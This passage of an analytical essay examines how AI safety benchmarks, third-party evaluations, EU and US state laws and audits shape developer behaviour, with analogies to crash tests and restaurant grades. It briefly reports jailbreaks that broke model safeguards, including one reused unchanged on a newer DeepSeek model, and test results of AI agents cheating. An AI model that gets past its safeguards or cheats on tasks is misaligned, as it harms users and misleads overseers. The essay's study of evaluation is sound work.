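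The code of practice fills in some of the detail of the Act's obligations. Signing it is optional, and companies can show that they comply in other ways. But the obligations themselves are binding, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could start demanding information, access to models or recalls. Ignoring the code is therefore riskier than ignoring a purely voluntary promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may also shape what people outside Europe expect of developers.

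The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's rules on external evaluation. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. They get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations. However, Charnock and colleagues complain that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

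The two exceptions could matter more than the rule. One applies when a company can't find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Capable evaluators are scarce, so a company that starts looking late may truthfully report that none was available.

The other is the exception for "similarly safe" models, which lets a company use a benchmark result to help avoid an outside evaluation. This is sensible for a minor update to a model that outsiders have already examined, but it works badly if the benchmarks barely distinguish between models, as is true of four of the five in HELM Safety. A company relying on such tests could claim the exception for a model that differs from its predecessor in ways the tests can't detect.

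### What three American states ask for

California, New York and Illinois have similarly worded laws that cover nearly the same companies. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evade human control. Most of the 12 hazards in AILuminate, such as defamation and bad medical advice, fall outside this definition.

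Under California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, a large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses risk thresholds and how it uses third parties. With each new frontier model, the company also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which could be not at all.

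The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. It lists the same framework topics as California's law, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting and publication requirements. New York might therefore be able to make companies publish particular test results without passing another law.

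None of these laws requires a particular benchmark score, but a company can accidentally make one binding on itself. Larkfield earlier promised on its website that Heron would refuse 95% of harmful requests, and nothing happened when Heron fell short. If Larkfield puts the same promise about weapons requests in its framework and then releases Heron with a refusal rate of 87%, it violates the framework, and New York can fine it up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The voluntary benchmark would then have legal force because Larkfield chose to rely on it.

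Companies can anticipate this, and Larkfield's lawyers would probably replace "95%" with "a robust level of refusals". The company could also lower the target later, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days, which would at least let anyone keeping a scorecard see the change. The fines are also a weak deterrent. A large developer has revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

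The ban on misleading statements may have more effect on how companies use benchmarks. In all three states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If Larkfield ran five tests of weapons risk, failed four and advertised the fifth, the advertisement could be misleading even if every word were true. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it would not apply to a company that honestly chose a poor test.

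### Auditing a company against its own promises

Illinois is the first state to require outside checks. From 2028, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that cleared its first chamber, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The audit report must name the auditors, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain their methods and be signed by the lead auditor.

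The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It chooses what to redact, but the redactions must be necessary for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and it must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. Illinois could therefore be in much the same position as the British committee chair who asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted findings.

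A bigger limitation is that the audits, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes them, confirm that companies comply with their own standards. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires an 80% refusal rate on weapons requests and Heron reaches 87%, while a rival's framework requires 95% and its model reaches 93%. The auditor would find that Larkfield met its target and the rival missed its own, although the rival's model is safer.

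Scorecards can correct for this. SaferAI grades how demanding each framework is but can't tell whether the company follows it, while an Illinois auditor will be able to check whether the company follows its framework but not grade how demanding it is. A reader with both documents would know that Larkfield had followed a weak framework. The law doesn't require anyone to compare the two, so journalists and non-profits will probably have to do it.

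### Turning a ranking into a minimum

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the AI Security Leaderboard, on which the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. The standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and methods for combining them. For each attack on the list, at least one competing developer already has a defense in a product people use.

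A ranking always puts one company last, however good the models are, whereas every company can meet a minimum, or fail it. A minimum also gives a buyer a yes or no, which is easier to write into a contract than third place out of four. FAR.AI suggests that governments require a minimum when they buy AI, use it to decide which models need the most testing, and refer to it in international talks. Governments have a better reason to require it than most buyers do, because they have to deal with the victims of an attack whichever company's model the attacker used.

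The minimum is also hard to call unrealistic because it is based on existing defences. FAR.AI cautions that passing doesn't certify a model as secure, and it deliberately left some attacks out of its tests.

The same design limits how much the standard can require. If the best-defended model stops nine out of ten dangerous attacks, a minimum based on current practice can't require developers to stop the tenth, even if that attack is enough to cause a disaster. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research group GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they should be strengthened as models become more capable. Copying the leading developers answers neither question, and if they get complacent, the minimum stays where it is while models become more dangerous.

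A purchasing rule would also have to specify which version of the standard applies, because FAR.AI intends to keep raising the standard as attacks change. If the rule named version 1.0, systems would soon be tested against outdated attacks. Naming "the latest version" would avoid this, but it would let a private non-profit change a government's requirements at any time. An official could review each new version before adopting it, which would be slower but would keep the decision with the government.

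The standard covers only resistance to attack. A chatbot that refused every request would pass, so a buyer would also need to test whether the product is useful.

### Licensed verifiers and a secret framework

Some legislators would prefer governments to approve the evaluators. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", from one member of each party, that would require large developers to hire federally licensed private verifiers to audit them. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system is feasible, and California's governor signed a law on verifiers in September 2026.

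The federal draft would make the audit mandatory for Larkfield and give the verifier a legal reason to demand internal records. Under open, voluntary benchmarking, Larkfield can refuse to cooperate, but anyone can test Heron, using any method, and publish the result. The two systems could coexist, but people might come to treat a licence as the only evidence that counts, and Larkfield could then respond to the university's 87% figure by pointing to its certificate. If Larkfield also chose and paid the verifier, the university's test might be more trustworthy than the official audit.

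The US government's own framework for evaluating frontier models is further from open benchmarking. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the Trump administration uses this unpublished security framework to decide which models companies can release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents and sued for them. By mid-September it had received 132 pages, with nearly all the useful content blacked out. The pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein.

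If Marcus is right about how the government uses it, the framework has the force that public benchmarks lack but little of what makes them useful. Because it is secret, outsiders can't check whether the tests measure anything important, or whether officials apply them equally to friendly and unfriendly companies. Other developers can't learn from a failure. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

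There are good reasons to keep parts of a security test secret. A government could still publish its criteria and withhold only the attacks, as MLCommons does for jailbreak testing.

### Do voluntary tests delay binding rules?

Critics of voluntary evaluation say that it takes the place of law. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) make this argument in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They write that in most industries, people first agree on a standard, through a process that gives weight to relevant experts and affected groups, and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, the evaluations come first, and companies and officials talk about them as if people had already agreed on a standard.

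This language helps the companies. A developer that builds a test for child safety or election misinformation starts to look like an authority on the subject, and deciding whose safety matters starts to look like an engineering problem. Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety". They also think the comparison with standards can be used to postpone regulation. Their example is Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI testing was far less mature than testing for cars and aircraft, and asked for money to improve AI testing.

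Abdu and Jacobs show convincingly that the language flatters companies, but their evidence that it delays laws is weaker. Their essay analyses what companies say and doesn't identify a bill that failed or stalled because of it. Amodei's remark about immature tests was true, and he said the money was needed so that a testing and auditing regime would work. Abdu and Jacobs would keep evaluation, but they want agreed standards to come first, and a say for experts in each kind of harm and for the people affected.

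Other critics object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, and want developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. If Larkfield may release Heron unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, every gap in the evidence counts in Larkfield's favour, including gaps caused by giving evaluators only a week.

The disagreement is mostly about what to do with inconclusive results. Suppose evaluators test 20 models, two of which are dangerous, and get conclusive results for half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. That leaves one dangerous model and nine safe ones with inconclusive results. If companies may release these ten, the dangerous model reaches the public. Blocking all ten prevents that but also holds back the nine safe models, which is justified if the dangerous model could kill millions of people but harder to defend if it would only produce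 rude replies.

The rules now in force mostly leave the burden of proof unchanged. None of the three state laws requires a company to get approval before release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) shifts the burden slightly toward companies. Its signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, so a company that wants to use a simpler method has to show that it is enough.

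Defenders of voluntary testing reply that lawmakers can't require a method that doesn't exist. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective rules and waiting leaves people exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. It also says that California needs to strengthen its evaluators. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the companies' reports. Abdu and Jacobs worry about this sort of overlap between industry, experts and government.

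The history of the audit requirement gives some support to the defenders. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois set its date two years earlier. The more voluntary work evaluators do beforehand, the weaker the case for delaying audits because evaluators are scarce.

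But California removed the audits from its law before passing it, and New York dropped its audit requirement too. The NYU Stern Center blames New York's decision on months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. That looks like ordinary lobbying, which would have happened with or without benchmarks. The Center also reports that technology companies lobbied fiercely in Illinois, with Anthropic and OpenAI as exceptions. Those two had more experience with outside evaluators than most of their competitors, and may have found an audit less alarming.

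Voluntary practice seems to have influenced what the laws say more than when they passed. In SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was too inconsistent, and it used this as a reason to legislate. But the law kept the voluntary system's main weakness, which is that companies write the frameworks that bind them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

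If companies had never published frameworks, California might have written stricter rules of its own, or it might have had nothing to copy and passed nothing. A state that now wants to demand more of companies could require auditors to compare each framework with the best commitments that other companies have published. This would require no new tests, and SaferAI's ratings already contain most of the comparison.

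## Whether developers act on outside findings

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly let developers decide whether to fix what an outside evaluator finds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is probably the largest attempt to count how often developers do so. It found an adequate public response to about one in seven serious findings.

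### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models and narrowed these down in stages.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
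| Those that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Of the 179, those with a specific and proportionate documented response | 25 (14%) |
| Of the 179, those without one | 154 (86%) |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide which hazards might be credible. This was a good choice because a company can't easily dismiss a finding about a risk that its industry has already said it takes seriously.

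A *documented response* is a specific change that a company publicly attributes to an outside finding, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on who can use it. Suppose the university reports that Heron explains how to make a nerve agent. A reply that Larkfield takes safety seriously would not count because it describes no specific change, and a new filter would not count if Larkfield never mentioned the university. A one-line warning above the recipe would be specific, and Larkfield could credit the university for it, but it would not be proportionate to the finding.

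Companies may therefore have responded publicly to some of the 154 findings, but only vaguely or partially. People can also disagree about which responses are proportionate. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Casper wrote with Brundage and many others, argues for stronger outside checks, and a developer might consider more of the responses proportionate than Casper would.

The Belfer Center team also looked for signs that policymakers had taken up the findings. They found such signs for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one involved binding action. This fits the pattern in legislation, where outside evaluation has influenced what officials discuss more than what they require.

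### Three kinds of follow-up

Anthropic has said publicly that it changed its defences in response to findings from the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders can tell who found the problem and that the company acted on it, which is the kind of evidence sought in the Belfer count.

Other fixes are harder to verify. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to mitigate them. This is the evaluator's own account, and under the Belfer definition it would count only if the companies had also described the changes and credited FAR.AI.

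DeepSeek is a fairly clear case of inaction. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One jailbreak developed for the previous model worked on V4-Pro unchanged. It was already public, so DeepSeek could have learned of the weakness before releasing the new model.

FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's later model and found that the old jailbreak still worked, which is stronger evidence of inaction than a missing announcement. If the jailbreak had stopped working, DeepSeek would probably deserve some credit, even if it had never mentioned the problem.

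### What silence can hide

Companies have reasons to fix a problem without announcing it. An announcement may tell attackers which weakness to look for in older versions or in competitors' models, and lawyers may worry about admitting that a product was dangerous. Some evaluators also report directly to developers, and their feedback needn't leave any public trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's work with developers.

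The Belfer figure is sensitive to how common silent fixes are. If s is the share of the other 154 findings that companies fixed without acknowledgement, then

share fixed = (25 + 154s) / 179

| Silent fixes among the 154 | Share of all 179 findings fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| One in ten | 23% |
| One in four | 35% |
| Half | 57% |
| All | 100% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond. Saying that developers ignore 86% of serious findings would go well beyond that conclusion.

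A developer's silence is also stronger evidence that a problem remains unfixed when the developer announces most of its fixes. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has fixed a given problem. If it announces 80% of its fixes, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 17%. If it announces 4%, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to 49%.

Some companies publish very little. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had published safety results that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, so a count of public responses will make developers like these look inactive even if they are not.

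Requiring public credit does help soft governance, though, because customers and lawmakers can't reward a fix they never hear about. A 57% repair rate with a 14% acknowledgement rate would be good for safety, but outsiders would have little idea which developers to trust.

Evaluators could measure silent fixes without revealing anything sensitive. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sharing anonymous, aggregate insights about recurring failures across evaluations. An evaluator could add, for example, that it had privately reported 40 weaknesses in a year and that 31 were gone when it retested. Readers wouldn't learn which company had fixed what, but they would have a much better estimate of how often developers fix reported weaknesses without announcing it.

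### What a response can't prove

A documented response can also overstate an evaluator's influence. Larkfield may have found the same weakness a month earlier and have been about to fix it. Crediting the university would then have no downside and would make Larkfield look cooperative. The 25 documented changes in the 179 cases are therefore compatible with a wide range of effects. If half of them would have happened anyway and there were no silent fixes, outside findings caused changes in only 7% of the cases. If half of the other 154 cases had silent fixes, and half of all fixes, documented and silent, would have happened anyway, the figure is 28%.

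Other events push companies to improve. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Those changes may have been more important than most of the fixes in the Belfer study. If a safety ranking had come out the same week, its publishers could easily have claimed that it caused the changes.

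Gray Swan's results provide a neat example of how this could mislead. In its test of how often agents cheat, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, cheated in 8.0%. Anyone who saw those scores after Gray Swan launched its public tracker might think that publicity had embarrassed Google into a large improvement. But the tracker appeared on 1 December, after Google had released both models, so its publication can't have caused the difference. (The two models may also differ in size and purpose.)

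Scorecard trends, such as Meta's rise in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), have the same problem.

### The companies named in Gender Shades

The best early evidence comes from facial analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell whether a face was male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

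*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products from the first audit and added two from companies that audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
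| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 8.66% and 6.60% of all faces in the follow-up test.

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, show what a company could still be selling by the time of the second. Their error rates in the second audit were similar to those of the named companies in the first. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos would probably have had much lower error rates by then. Publicity seems the most likely reason for at least part of the difference between them and the named companies.

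The comparison has a serious gap because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. Amazon's error rate could have fallen somewhat without any publicity. A fall of nearly 30 points seems unlikely, since the rate would have had to start at 60%, and guessing at random would give about 50%. The comparison also covered only five companies, and the researchers hadn't chosen at random which ones to name first.

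The size of the gap also depends on which companies we compare. Microsoft and Face++ did far better than either unnamed company, but IBM's lead over Kairos was only 5.5 points. The test contained 271 darker-skinned women, so that lead amounts to about 15 faces, which chance could explain.

The named companies had also seen the first audit and knew roughly what kind of photographs a second one would use. They may have improved more on these posed, well-lit portraits of politicians than on ordinary pictures. A test with new photographs from another source would have helped show whether the improvement extended beyond such portraits.

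Even a real improvement in accuracy might not have reduced harm. A business that used the software to count shoppers would make fewer mistakes about Black women, but some people might have been worse off if greater accuracy made police more willing to use facial analysis.

Developers' later decisions are harder to attribute to an audit. In June 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law. These were much bigger steps than a software update, but they came within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, during nationwide protests about policing. The audits gave critics good evidence, but the protests probably determined when the companies acted.

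In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote that researchers still struggled to understand what audits achieve in the real world. I think their original study remains good evidence that naming companies can produce quick improvements when the defect is easy to measure and there is a known way to reduce it. That description partly fits jailbreaks but hardly fits a company's willingness to delay a dangerous model.

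### What users of benchmarks say

Interviews can help explain why developers did or didn't respond to a finding, although people may not remember or admit their real reasons. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States in September 2024. They included academics, policy analysts, industry researchers and product managers, all of whom had used benchmarks at work or decided not to.

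People in every group were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough for measuring progress in research. People in product and policy jobs often thought these benchmarks weren't good enough for important decisions, because the tasks didn't resemble how anyone would use the model. Many relied on their own tests, but those were often unsatisfactory too.

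The most interesting finding for soft governance is that benchmarks were more useful for rejecting a model than for choosing one. A low score could stop a company from using a model, but a high score didn't guarantee that the company would use it. If buyers treated safety scores this way, Larkfield would have good reason to get Heron out of the bottom group but much less reason to move it from third place to first.

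However, the interviews covered benchmarks in general, most of which measure capability. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, recommendations and social media, so people with strong opinions about benchmarks may have been more likely to take part. The interviews are also more than two years old. They are better evidence of how these decisions can work than of how often each outcome occurs.

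For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one in academia at the time, and they had worked on subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health.

These developers generally didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but still said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". Even those who had tailored their work to clients or piloted it with them lacked wider feedback. Not knowing who uses a safety test makes it hard to improve it for those users.

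The industry participants didn't rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), usage records, and user feedback, including complaints. One participant complained that a bad score has no clear consequences, while a good one lets a company say its product is fine. Another hoped benchmarks could provide accountability independent of developers' own work, but worried that benchmarks gave a false sense of safety.

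Five interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and developers might take a test for biological weapons more seriously than one for offensive language. But the answers suggest another reason why the Belfer study found so few documented responses. If Larkfield learns about a weakness from its own users before it reads the university's report, it has no reason to credit the university, and it wouldn't be dishonest to leave the report unmentioned.

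Li and colleagues also found that experts can disagree about what counts as a failure. One participant described psychiatrists struggling to agree on which chatbot responses were harmful, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. A company could reasonably dispute a poor mental-health score on those grounds, but it would have a much weaker case if its model had given working instructions for a nerve agent.

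### How companies reacted to FAR.AI's ranking

FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking was a good test of whether publicity gets developers to act, because it named the companies and used a simple measure. It also found a large difference: Grok and Gemini were much easier to break than the Claude and GPT models, which withstood the attacks.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told a journalist that the ranking wasn't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that Google was constantly improving its safeguards. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, didn't respond to the journalist's request for comment. As of early December, neither company seems to have publicly attributed a specific change to the ranking.

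Shah's point about severity is fair, since an attack that gets a model to repeat a textbook is less worrying than one that gets it to solve a difficult technical problem. But the test's incompleteness is a weak defense for Google. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed a low-effort attacker, so a more complete test would probably find more ways to break Gemini. The objection also doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competing models.

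Anthropic, whose model had done well, said the findings reflected its "sustained investment" in safeguards. This is probably true, and it also promotes the company. OpenAI didn't respond to the journalist although its model had done equally well, so xAI's silence alone isn't evidence that it was embarrassed or indifferent.

Four months may be too short to judge. FAR.AI writes that the best safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, so a company that started in August 2026 might not catch up until late 2027. But it also says that every weakness it found has a known defence, and that some attacks used parts anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Google and xAI should have been able to fix at least some of the weaknesses quickly. Repeating the original attacks on their newest models would show whether they had.

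FAR.AI reported weaknesses to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and their newer models led its ranking the following year. The private feedback may have helped. Or the two companies may have been more willing both to work with outsiders and to spend money on security, without one leading to the other. They may also have learned what kind of attacks FAR.AI uses, but this is less likely to be the full explanation because OpenAI's newest model also does well in Gray Swan's separate tests.

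### What overseers in other industries have

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI lacks formal arrangements for getting access, requiring a response, fixing problems, verifying fixes and following up. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

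At present, the university emails its report to Larkfield and may never hear back. Under a formal system, Larkfield might have 30 days to say in writing what it would change and by when, or why it disagreed. Someone would then test Heron again and publish the result. Larkfield could still refuse to make a change, but people would notice.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can't order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to give a formal written response within 90 days. A similar rule for serious AI findings would require developers to respond without giving evaluators direct power over them. It would also make work like the Belfer study much easier.

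Kalkar and colleagues propose a stricter process for organisations that verify AI systems. A company would document its corrections and its reasons for them. The evaluator would then retest the product in the settings where people use it and check for *regressions*, which are problems the corrections caused elsewhere. For example, if Larkfield stopped Heron discussing nerve agents by making it refuse every question about chemistry, that would fix the original problem but make the product worse for students.

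Publishing findings on a fixed schedule would also help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators working inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every three months. It argues that the detail lets readers judge whether a company's proposed action is adequate. With regular reports, an unresolved problem would become more visible each time it reappeared.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Only an assessment that finds a blind spot requires OpenAI to act. If OpenAI is already fixing these blind spots, promising to publish a response to every such finding would be a small additional commitment.

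### A study that could isolate the effect

To find out whether publicity changes what developers do, evaluators would need to know what the same developers would have done without it. The most convincing way is to decide at random which findings to publicise. A study could work like this:

1. Several evaluators agree in advance what counts as a serious finding and what counts as a fix.
2. They report every finding privately to the developer, with the same amount of detail.
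3. A random half go public immediately with the company's name. The other half stay private for six months.
4. After six months, testers who don't know which half a finding belongs to check every weakness again, using new requests that the developer hasn't seen.

The effect of publicity is then

effect = share of publicised findings fixed − share of private findings fixed

If developers fixed 60% of the publicised weaknesses and 40% of the private ones, publicity would have added 20 percentage points to the fix rate. Improvements that would have happened anyway should appear equally in both groups and cancel out. Retesting also captures unannounced fixes, which avoids the main weakness of the Belfer study.

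Delaying publication of half the findings raises an ethical problem, since customers might keep using an unsafe product. The harm is limited because the developer learns about every weakness immediately. Security researchers already tend to give companies time to fix a flaw before revealing it. Evaluators could leave the most dangerous findings out of the experiment and handle them however seemed safest.

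A bigger obstacle is the number of findings needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% at the usual level of statistical significance, the study would need about 190 findings, split evenly between the two halves. The Belfer researchers identified 179 significant findings in reports covering nearly three and a half years. Detecting a larger rise, from 30% to 70%, would require only about 42.

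Those calculations assume, unrealistically, that each finding is independent. Most findings concern a small number of developers, and one new filter at Larkfield could fix ten weaknesses at once, including some that were still private. Developers might also fix the private weaknesses because they expect publication six months later. Both problems would shrink the measured difference between the publicised and private halves, so a study that found no difference wouldn't show that publicity has no effect.

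Gray Swan could try a smaller version sooner. It has already run the same private test items for chemical and biological misuse on 54 models, so it has the earlier scores that Amazon and Kairos lacked. Before releasing its next few benchmarks, it could choose at random which to publish first, then compare how much new models improved on each. Someone else should repeat some of the tests, which rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% had results from only one party.

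## What safety ratings achieved in other industries

Nobody has run such an experiment on AI evaluations, but other industries have been rated for decades, and researchers have studied the effects of some of those ratings. Ratings of cars, restaurants, heart surgeons and countries had very different results. None of them obliged anyone to earn a good score, unlike the statutory bodies in the Belfer study. But some of the raters had access that AI evaluators seldom have. Los Angeles County's inspectors could enter any restaurant kitchen, and New York and Pennsylvania made hospitals report surgical deaths.

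### Crash tests for new cars

Euro NCAP, a European programme that crashes new cars and publishes the results, released its first ratings in February 1997. According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, each car originally went through a frontal crash and a side impact, in which a barrier on a trolley struck the driver's door at 30 mph. The combined results earned the car up to four stars for protecting the people inside. Laboratory tests of the bonnet and bumper determined a separate rating, also out of four, for protecting pedestrians.

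The best of the first seven small cars Euro NCAP tested, the Ford Fiesta, got three stars. The Rover 100 got one, and Rover withdrew it from sale a few months later, though its design dated from 1980, so it may not have had long left anyway. Carmakers attacked the tests, claiming that they would have to build cars "like battering rams" to pass and that four stars were impossible, according to the AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later, Volvo's S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997).

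Renault is the best example of a company improving its product because of a score. Its Laguna got only three stars, and Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that the disappointed company then made safety a priority. In 2001, after Euro NCAP had raised the maximum to five stars, the next Laguna became the first car to earn all five. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* attributes the rating to better head protection in side impacts and seatbelts that reduced chest injuries. Both changes should help in real crashes as well as in the test.

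The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. This difference doesn't prove that the ratings caused all of the improvement. Highly rated cars may have been newer or heavier, or had more careful drivers, and new safety laws were also changing how companies designed cars. For AI benchmarks, there is little evidence of this kind linking scores to what happens outside the test.

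The Commission also cites a fall of about a third in the chance of a life-threatening injury since a similar American programme began. That figure comes from the crash tests themselves, so, like Heron's refusal rate, it measures test performance rather than actual harm. Australian research is more useful because it found a good correlation between test results and injuries recorded in real crashes.

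The main failure was pedestrian protection. When the Commission wrote, only one car had four stars for it and fewer than 7% had three. The Commission expected little improvement until new legislation took effect. Euro NCAP tested pedestrian protection on the same cars and published the results, so carmakers weren't simply diverting effort towards whatever it measured. Pedestrian protection may have been harder to engineer, but a more likely explanation is that car buyers cared more about their own safety than that of pedestrians.

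### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began turning restaurants' inspection scores into letter grades for display to customers. Restaurants received an A for at least 90 points out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, and a C for 70 to 79. Five years later, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, diners had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%.

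The last finding became a standard argument for publishing ratings. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the finding in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting grades.

The estimate relied on two comparisons, one between Los Angeles and the rest of California and one between food-borne illness and other digestive disorders:

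effect = (food-borne change in Los Angeles − food-borne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in Los Angeles − other digestive change elsewhere)

The second bracket removes anything that affected all digestive admissions in Los Angeles, such as a change in hospital policy. But the method still assumes that, apart from such general changes, food-borne illness would have followed the same trend in Los Angeles as elsewhere if the grades had not been introduced.

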